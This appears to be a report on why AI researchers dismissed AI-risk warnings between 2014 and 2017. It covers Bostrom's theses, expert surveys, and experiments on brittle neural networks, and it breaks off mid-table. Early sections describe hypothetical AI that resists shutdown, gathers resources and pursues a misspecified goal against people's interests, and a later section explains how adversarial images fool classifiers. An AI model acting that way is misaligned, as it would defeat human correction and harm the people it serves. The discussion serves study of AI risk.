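# Why mainstream AI researchers dismissed warnings about AI risk, 2014–2017

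## What were AI researchers warned about, and how did they answer?

Between 2014 and 2017, a philosopher, a famous physicist, several technology executives and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publicly warned that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many prominent AI researchers dismissed these warnings. People who gave the warnings attributed this to group loyalty, fear of regulation and career interests. The researchers who dismissed them said they worked daily with AI systems that barely functioned, and that few of the people giving the warnings had ever built one.

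### The argument in brief

Much of the dispute stemmed from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best people in nearly every field. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) explained that its case rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It is logically possible, for example, for a mind as able as Einstein's to want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so very different machines would tend to adopt them. These instrumental subgoals include staying switched on, keeping one's goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

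Suppose engineers tell a very capable machine to keep people safe and happy. In an example that Brundage takes from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, it might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". This would prevent accidents and make people feel good, but the engineers forgot to specify that people also want to live their lives. This mismatch between the objective a machine pursues and what people want is called misalignment, and it requires no malice. The machine would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't keep people safe while off, and to gather money, electricity and computers that would help it stop them.

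Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described the same worry as an optimization problem in November 2014. A system chooses values for *n* variables to maximize an objective that depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The objective doesn't constrain the other *n* − *k* variables, so the system will often set them to extreme values if that increases the objective even slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the solution can be terrible for them. In the coffin example, the engineers left freedom to move out of the objective.

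The argument does not require human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, to arrive soon. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014, he wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to start at once because they thought that making such machines safe would take several decades. There was more disagreement about how suddenly a machine might pull ahead. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is many separate mental skills, which many people improve in many places, so he did not expect any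 one project to do so. Brundage thought Bostrom's book had shown that the risk deserved research, but he did not think it had settled how suddenly a machine might pull ahead.

### From Bostrom's book to Musk's speech

The warnings reached the public mostly through people more famous than Bostrom. In 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told students at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", a remark Fortune (2023) later reprinted. On December 2 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already published a rebuttal on November 11, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published his own within days of Hawking's interview.

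An open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, appeared in January 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or machines escaping control, and its wording is milder than Fortune's (2015) description of it as urging caution suggests. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it. The earliest signatories included Russell, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Etzioni, Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the neural-network methods then transforming the field. Etzioni, LeCun and Bengio all publicly played down the danger at about that time, so a signature is weak evidence of what anyone thought about superintelligence.

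Later that month Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sided with Musk in reply to a question on Reddit, adding that he did not "understand why some people are not concerned" (Quartz, *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*). In 2016 Etzioni and Russell argued in *MIT Technology Review* over what experts believed. In July 2017 Musk urged US state governors to regulate AI before it did harm (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*).

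Press coverage often presented the debate as celebrities against experts. In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft manager, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and then quoted several researchers who were unworried. The blogger Scott Alexander responded the same month with a counter-list in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. His list included Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; David McAllester, a machine-learning professor in Chicago; and Steve Omohundro, whose work on the basic drives of AI systems preceded Bostrom's book. Alexander's criteria were loose. He included anyone who expected superintelligence fairly soon *or* thought it extremely risky, so the list also has the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's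 heirs. Without such names, the list still contains leading researchers.

In this report, advocates are people who believed in those years that the risk deserved serious work immediately, including Bostrom, Musk and Russell. Skeptics are AI researchers who publicly rejected the risk claims or played them down: Brooks, Etzioni, LeCun, Bengio at the time, and Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. A mainstream researcher is anyone with a recognized record in the field's universities or industrial laboratories, whatever their view of the risk, so Russell was both a mainstream researcher and an advocate. Some people were not clearly advocates or skeptics. Eric Horvitz, who headed Microsoft Research, said he did not believe that people would lose control of AI, but he had also said that even a small chance of it justified some work.

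### Four kinds of dismissal

**It is impossible.** In a reply that Brundage quotes, Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall". The difficulty of thinking might grow exponentially, stopping machines at about the same level as people. That might also explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. In AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a quarter of respondents went further, answering "Never" when Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive. The journalist Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* argues that a machine could still exceed people in all the dimensions that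 matter.

**It is too far off.** Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In his Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he based this on how little existing machines understood. A Roomba, for example, cannot tell a person from any other obstacle. This was probably the skeptics' most natural reply, but it only partly answers the advocates' case. Someone who believes that safety work needs decades can agree that the danger is distant and still want to start now, though that would be much harder to defend if the danger were several centuries away.

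**It would not be dangerous.** Etzioni complained that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". In a passage reprinted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared an AI with purposes of its own to a calculator that starts making its own calculations. This is a good answer to films about rebellious computers, but it mostly misses Bostrom's argument, in which the machine never invents a purpose and only pursues the one people gave it. To answer Bostrom, Etzioni would also have needed the premise that people will not build highly capable machines that make and carry out plans by themselves.

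**Talking about AI risk does harm.** Bengio told Popular Science in March 2015 (*Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*) that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it could confuse the public and put off students and investors, and that some unbalanced person might attack researchers. Lanier, a computer scientist though not a mainstream AI researcher, argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that grand talk about thinking machines had repeatedly ended in AI winters, periods when disappointed expectations led to funding cuts and ruined careers.

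One person could hold several of these views at once, as Bengio did, but only some of them bear on whether the risk claims are true. If superintelligence is impossible, the claims are false. If talk of extinction scares students away, the claims may still be true, and the harm is at most a reason to word them carefully. A researcher who concludes that the claims are wrong because they are damaging is treating a motive for rejecting them as evidence against them.

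### Reasons and motives

The skeptics explained their position by giving reasons, meaning considerations that bear on whether a claim is true. Erik Sofge, who interviewed several of them for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), described genuine researchers as people who "grapple with making systems that work at all". A rival account explained the skeptics' position by their motives, meaning interests, loyalties or feelings that lead someone to accept or reject a claim whether or not it is true. The bluntest version appeared early, in a thread on Etzioni's essay on the web forum LessWrong, where a commenter could not believe that a smart person would reason that way and concluded, "It must be motivated cognition."

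Skeptics also offered psychological explanations for their opponents' views. Etzioni, for example, traced the fear of AI to people's fear of becoming irrelevant. Advocates had interests of their own. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of the $10 million Musk gave for AI safety research was to go toward a center led by Bostrom.

None of this settles who was right. Etzioni ran an AI institute and had a strong interest in AI having a good reputation, but whether intelligence brings autonomy with it depends on how machines work, not on his motives. Rejecting his argument because of those motives would be an ad hominem. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, accused Etzioni himself of arguing ad hominem, and he apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump.

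Motives matter when people rely on someone's word, as most of the public had to. Suppose a disinterested expert would dismiss a false alarm nine times in ten and a true one three times in ten. A dismissal is then three times as likely if the alarm is false, which makes it useful evidence that the alarm is false. If the expert has such a strong stake that they also dismiss true alarms nine times in ten, the ratio drops to one and a dismissal is not evidence either way, though any argument the expert gave still needs an answer. Alexander saw a problem for the other side too, since anyone who distrusts AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant has nobody left to trust. A reader objected that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then people have to judge the arguments without relying on anyone's authority.

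Some critics may also have misunderstood the warnings, in which case they could have been sincere and had no interests to protect. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) offered the charitable guess that some had not yet had time to read Bostrom. Two months later, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) suggested that someone who spends the day testing edge-detection software will hear "AI risk" and picture naive technophobes afraid of robots.

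### Four tests

Nobody can read motives directly, but the two kinds of explanation lead to different expectations about what researchers said and did.

| Test | If reasons drove the doubt, expect | If motives drove the doubt, expect |
|---|---|---|
| What did people say of their own reasons, in public and in private? | The same grounds in both settings | More worry in private, or more talk of money, status and regulation |
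| Did colleagues with the same experience or interests disagree? | Agreement among people with similar experience, whatever their interests | Agreement among people with similar interests, whatever their experience |
| Did views move when the evidence moved? | Less doubt as AI improved or misbehaved in the predicted ways | The same doubt, perhaps on new grounds |
| Did views move when interests moved? | Little change | Shifts after a new job, new funding or a threatened law |

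Few private statements are available, and those are often second-hand. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". That fits the motive account, but Russell was an advocate, he gave no names, and he was describing people who had kept quiet, which is less serious than dismissing a danger one believes in.

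Disagreement among similar people is evidence against both accounts. Gates and Horvitz both had close ties to Microsoft and an interest in its success, but in January 2015 they publicly took opposite views, as HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* reported. Legg had the technical experience that supposedly made researchers doubt the risk, as well as a large commercial stake in AI, and still warned of it. But experience and financial interest usually come together, because the people who build AI also earn money from it. The best evidence would come from people with only one of the two, such as a retired researcher with no company shares or an investor who has never trained a model.

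The evidence that should change a researcher's mind depends on why they dismissed the warnings. Those who thought human-level AI was centuries away should become less confident as machines improve. Progress alone need not persuade those who thought capable machines would be harmless; for them, the relevant evidence is whether such machines resist correction or pursue subgoals that nobody asked for. Researchers who objected mainly to the ignorance of outsiders should have listened more closely once Russell gave the same warning.

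The effect of changes in researchers' financial interests is the hardest to isolate, because the breakthroughs that made powerful AI look closer also made its builders richer. Cases where the evidence and the money pushed in opposite directions are more informative. It would be hard to attribute a researcher's growing worry to self-interest if their stake in AI was also growing, or to evidence alone if the worry began the day they left the company.

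## How many AI researchers rejected the warnings?

Brooks, Etzioni, LeCun, Bengio and Ng were prominent, but the views of five people don't show what a field of thousands believed. Alexander's counter-list has the same weakness. There is a widespread dismissal to explain only if most researchers agreed with the skeptics. If few did, it makes more sense to ask why those few were so confident and why their colleagues let them speak for the field.

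Three surveys help answer this question. Müller and Bostrom ran the first in 2012 and 2013, before the public dispute began, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni ran the second in March 2016. The third, of machine-learning researchers, took place that May and June, and Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

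| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Any question about harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited group | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 (29%) | Yes |
| Etzioni | 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 80 (41%) | No |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,634 authors of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 | 352 (21%) | Yes |

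### The most-cited researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to about 550 people in four groups. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organized or hosted. One conference was on the philosophy of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence, a branch of the field whose members want to build machines with broad human abilities. These two groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so the survey's best-known figure, a 31% chance that advanced AI turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity, is weak evidence of what mainstream researchers thought. The most-cited authors are a better guide because they were senior people who mostly did technical work.

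Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer in the most-cited group was a 10% chance of such machines by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The group's median estimate of the chance that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions was 5% within two years of that point and 50% within thirty. Among the general-intelligence conference attendees, the thirty-year figure was 90%.

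Respondents also assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, the most-cited researchers gave 20% to "extremely good", 40% to "on balance good", 19% to roughly neutral, 13% to "on balance bad" and 8% to "extremely bad", which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. The general-intelligence group gave that last outcome 24% on average. A few very worried people can raise an average a good deal. Dafoe and Russell later avoided this problem by reporting that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. However, "on balance bad" could cover mass unemployment, so these respondents did not necessarily fear losing control of machines.

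"More than half" of the 29 respondents could be as few as 15 people. Muehlhauser introduced these results in his World Economic Forum article as a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", but that phrase describes the 100 people who received the questionnaire, 71 of whom did not answer it.

Computer scientists were already divided over the risk in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from that period, which included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

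### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on such surveys and arranged another. On his behalf, AAAI emailed its Fellows, people it honors for significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The anonymous questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "Never".

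In September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* ran Etzioni's account of these results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" considered it one. Etzioni reasoned that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5% of the respondents as agreeing with him. He printed some of their comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduced several of them. One Fellow expected superintelligence to take "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

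Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine. Their main objection was that Etzioni had only asked respondents when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from their answers whether they saw AI as a threat. Russell was one of the respondents who had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people warning about AI risk among the experts who saw no threat. The same reasoning would have classed Bostrom as unworried, since he thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early.

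Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two surveys conflicted. More than half of Bostrom's respondents gave a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and superintelligence would presumably take longer. So one would expect most experts to choose Etzioni's third option whatever they thought of the danger. Dafoe and Russell argued that being 25 years away does not make a danger harmless, or people could ignore climate change too. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

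Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's figures could not support his headline, but their alternative, which they seem to have meant as a parody, would have been no better. Fellows who thought superintelligence unlikely but possible had no option except a date, and the third option covered both 30 years and 500. Carmichael (2016), who spoke to Etzioni for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many respondents would have picked "several centuries" if they could. Someone who expects to wait that long has much less reason to start safety work now. Dafoe and Russell also passed over the 20 Fellows who answered "Never". Those Fellows were not asked about danger either, but anyone who thinks superintelligence impossible must also think that it will never threaten anyone.

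Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He said that he should not have quoted the comparison to Trump and that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that people should judge statements about AI risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the objection that he had never asked about danger.

His view was milder than the headline. He told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more, but he objected to calling it urgent.

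### Russell's argument in front of machine-learning researchers

When he wrote the reply, Dafoe had already helped to run a survey that did ask about the danger. Its respondents had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. The researchers showed people the passage from November 2014 in which Russell described misalignment as an optimization problem. They then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem today. Grace and colleagues reported these answers:

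| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it today, compared with other AI problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

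Although 70% of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, 63% thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, wrote about the survey in Slate Star Codex and found this combination puzzling. He compared the researchers to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries. The comparison implies hypocrisy, which is unfair to at least some of them. A researcher can consistently believe that a problem will matter a great deal and that nobody can do much about it until the machines are easier to picture, though advocates disputed the second belief.

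At least half of the respondents gave a 5% chance or more to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chances were 5% for "extremely bad", 10% for "on balance bad", 25% for "on balance good" and 20% for "extremely good". Alexander thought these figures were much the same as those from the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but he was comparing medians with averages, which can differ widely when a few people give very high answers. AI Impacts, the project through which Grace and Salvatier ran the survey, was struck that scientists would give such odds to their own field's work, but also allowed that people may be bad at using small probabilities.

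Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and 12% wanted a lower one. This is weaker evidence of worry than it looks, because the questionnaire defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Its examples included making learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, mathematically verifying software and studying public policy, as well as long-term existential risk. A researcher who thought Bostrom's book absurd could have answered "more" because they wanted more reliable medical software.

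Many respondents also doubted the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years. Half gave it no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and only 29% thought it likely.

### Who replied, and how much they had thought about it

In all three surveys, most recipients did not respond, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. For example, 20 of the 193 AAAI Fellows answered "Never". The true share of Fellows who held that view could be anywhere from 10%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 69%, if all of them did.

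Dismissive people may have been especially likely to avoid Müller and Bostrom's survey. The invitation to the most-cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle includes the word "Dangers". Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote the 1972 critique of AI *What Computers Can't Do*, was invited as part of another group and refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom later pressed 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied. Two then answered, and both expected capable machines sooner than their group's average. This is slight evidence that dismissive people were not more likely to stay away, but two people are too few to represent the 71 who had not replied.

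Grace and her colleagues took more care. Their invitation did not mention the subject, and they offered payment. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the organizers' names and employers appeared only on the last page. Grace and Salvatier gave their employer as MIRI, the nonprofit Muehlhauser had run, and a skeptic who saw this at the start might well have abandoned the survey.

The respondents were somewhat junior, averaging 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,528 and 11.1 in a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, and found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI. They did not test whether either predicted views about danger. The best-known skeptics were senior, so the survey may understate dismissal among the people journalists called.

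The respondents also may not have had opinions to report. When asked how much they had previously thought about when human-level AI would arrive, 33% answered "a little" or "very little", and 39% said they had thought about it enough to have views of their own. Their dates varied greatly with the wording of the question. According to AI Impacts, people who were asked when machines would be able to do every task gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance. Those asked first about particular jobs and then about all occupations gave 90 years, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job.

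Answers about Russell's argument were probably just as easy to sway. Respondents read a clear case for concern, by a co-author of the field's standard textbook, and no case against it. Some probably agreed because the passage sounded reasonable. The passage also doesn't mention extinction. It ends with King Midas and a solution that "may be highly undesirable", which a working programmer could take to mean an ordinary bug. The 70% is therefore best read as the share who found the argument respectable when they saw it, and fewer would have raised the problem unprompted.

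### What signing the open letter meant

Advocates could also point to the open letter of January 2015, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by January 11, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER had organized a private conference with the Future of Life Institute shortly before, and CRASSH, another Cambridge research center, reported that the letter came out of that meeting. The early signers were therefore partly people whom these two organizations, both concerned with human extinction, knew and could persuade. The thousands who signed later included students, filmmakers and health-care workers. Nobody recorded how many researchers saw the letter and declined to sign, so no percentage can be calculated from it.

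People on both sides read more into the letter than it contained. Gizmodo's headline was "Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks". Others called the accompanying research agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and his co-authors rejected in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter called for research that almost any engineer would want, so skeptics such as Etzioni and LeCun could sign it.

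*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* shows that research on making AI do what people intend was respectable by early 2015. Its signatories included the sitting presidents of AAAI and of the field's main international conference organization, all three founders of DeepMind, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers who wanted to do this work could cite them, but those who wanted to talk about machines escaping human control had much less backing.

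### A large minority

The two questions about Russell's argument allow a rough estimate of how the field divided. Of the respondents, 30% thought the problem unreal or unimportant, and 63% thought work on it less valuable than other work. If the second group included everyone in the first, as seems likely, then another 33% thought the problem at least moderately important but still ranked work on it below other research. The remaining 36% thought such work at least as valuable as other research.

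A sizable minority of respondents, about three in ten, dismissed the warnings outright. The share falls to one in ten if only "not a real problem" counts as dismissal. On a strict reading, a third saw the problem as real but not urgent. Respondents who ranked a possible threat to humanity level with ordinary research problems are hard to call alarmed, and including them raises that share to about six in ten.

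By the same measure, the advocates were a smaller minority than the skeptics. Only about 8% thought the problem was more valuable to work on than others in the field. Most of Etzioni's colleagues agreed with him when he told reporters that the danger was not pressing, but most did not believe there was no threat, the view that a headline he allowed attributed to experts.

The survey also hints at why so many researchers ranked the problem low. AI Impacts sorted 74 written answers to a question about the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns about AI. The most common complaint, in 13 answers, was that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Another 10 said that people overestimated what existing systems could do. Two said that powerful AI was closer than people thought.

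## Did work with unreliable systems justify the doubt?

Many of that survey's written answers complained that outsiders overrated existing AI. This was also the skeptics' main explanation of their own doubt. They said that people who build AI know how hard it is to make anything work. They were mostly right about the systems they had. Those systems gave them a reason to expect human-level AI later rather than sooner, though a weaker one than many of them thought, and almost no reason to expect that it would be safe once it arrived.

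### What the builders reported

For his January 2015 article in Popular Science, Sofge chose researchers for their record in machine learning, not their published opinions. They included LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix. Vicarious was a California start-up working on machines that learn, and Musk said he had invested in it to keep an eye on AI. The company believed superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident." Sofge asked Phoenix what the company did to guard against superintelligence and concluded that the subject was "simply not on their radar." Another interviewee said researchers would be "baffled" if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse, and that they were far from even that. According to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), Bengio had made a similar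 comparison with a mouse in 2012 but added, "But ask me again in 10 years."

Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that AI had been a disappointment for many years and that he used to think the field should call itself "artificial stupidity." He also gave a technical reason for doubting that a machine could rapidly improve itself. Machine learning meant slowly extracting information from millions of examples, many of which people had to prepare by hand, for instance by marking which parts of a street scene were road and which were pedestrians. A machine trained this way did improve itself, but only slowly and in one specialty. Bengio still thought that people ought to discuss the eventual consequences of AI.

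Other researchers stressed how narrow the successes were. LeCun pointed out, in a statement that Muehlhauser reproduced, that a $30 toy could beat most people at chess, while nobody knew how to build a machine with general intelligence. Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, took some dangers seriously, such as trading programs that crash the economy. But he told Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were unrealistic. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said in an October 2017 interview that he saw "no credible research path" to self-conscious programs that set their own goals (Lashinsky (2017), *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over*). Littman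 and Socher were probably right on these points, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine that wakes up or chooses its own goals.

Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had contributed to the January 2015 open letter, gave a more mathematical reason. He said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that people with 20 or 30 years in the field "know this problem of complexity and scaling a little better" than newcomers. On many problems, the work grows exponentially with the problem's size. If each extra variable doubles the number of combinations a program has to search, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A machine that seized enormous computing power might therefore become only slightly more capable.

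Selman's point is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence rises automatically with computing power, but it is a weaker reason to think that machines will stay below the level of people. People face the same explosion of combinations and still write programs and prove theorems, because they find shortcuts instead of searching every combination. Nothing in the mathematics prevents machines from finding shortcuts too.

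### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks gave the best-known statement of the hands-on account in July 2017, after Musk's speech to the governors. He said that people who work in AI know "how hard it is to get anything to actually work" as a finished product (interview quoted in AIwire's *Regulate AI?*). That difficulty explains why builders were unimpressed. Brooks had a separate argument for why intelligent outsiders were so impressed. He gave an early version in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks 2015) and expanded it in a September essay on seven common mistakes about the future of AI (Brooks 2017).

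The argument starts from how people judge each other. A visitor to a foreign city who gets clear, confident directions from a stranger assumes that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus. This is usually a safe guess, because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who knows the streets has probably lived there for a while and taken a bus.

Brooks then imagines a person who looks at a photograph and says it shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can do that also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, that people can't eat one, and that a three-month-old can't play. Image-labeling programs in 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer questions about any of this. They had learned to match pictures with words, which a program can do fairly well without any information about what babies can do or what Frisbees are made of.

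Good performance at a task is much weaker evidence of wider competence in a machine than in a person. Brooks thought that people who overlooked this difference had badly overestimated AI. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, they imagined a mind that could do almost anything. Brooks wrote that a good human player could adapt to a slight change in the rules, but AlphaGo couldn't. He also blamed words like "learn" and "play", which cover a wide range of abilities in people but which researchers were applying to programs that had only a small part of that range.

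I find little to dispute in the premise, and few advocates did either.

 

The argument does not apply to Bostrom, who published his book before AlphaGo existed and whose case does not depend on any program of the time being intelligent. It also holds for failures as much as for successes. In another of Brooks's examples, a hardware-store employee sends a customer who wants electrical fittings to the garden tools, and the customer sensibly stops asking that employee for directions. But if a machine's abilities don't go together the way a person's do, a program that can't tell whether a Frisbee is edible might still be very good at something that matters more.

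### Experiments on brittle systems

A brittle system works in the conditions its builders prepared it for and fails when those conditions change slightly. Several experiments from these years showed that the best systems were brittle in ways that people are not.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered images so slightly that people could still recognize them easily, but neural networks could not. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, in which it multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of *n* pixels by at most a small amount *ε*. If the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, all the changes push the sum in the same direction and shift it by a total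 of *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For a picture with 784 pixels and an *ε* of 0.25, the shift is 196*m*. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the sum by only about 7*m* if the weights were of similar size.

Real networks are more complicated than one sum, so the researchers used calculus to find whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. One network they tested misread only 0.94% of ordinary handwritten digits. It misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. In the most famous example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to see.

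Goodfellow and his colleagues compared such networks to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. They also partly fixed the weakness by including altered digits in the training, which cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still very confident in its remaining mistakes. Somebody has to construct these images on purpose, so the 89.4% is weak evidence of how often a network would fail in ordinary use.

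Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for meaningless images that a network would confidently recognize. They started with random patterns, made random changes, and kept whichever images raised the confidence of a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence across 1,000 categories was 88%, about what the network gave to real photographs. Many of the images scored above 99.99% and looked to people like abstract patterns. The researchers also retrained a similar network for handwritten digits, with the fooling images added as a separate category. It learned to reject those images, but a new search soon found others that fooled it.

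*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a Vicarious paper whose co-authors included George and Phoenix, came close to directly testing Brooks's claim about changed rules. It used the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The researchers trained A3C, a leading game-learning program, on the standard game and then had it play altered versions with no further practice. They compared it with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and uses them to plan.

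| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus information about objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that move when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

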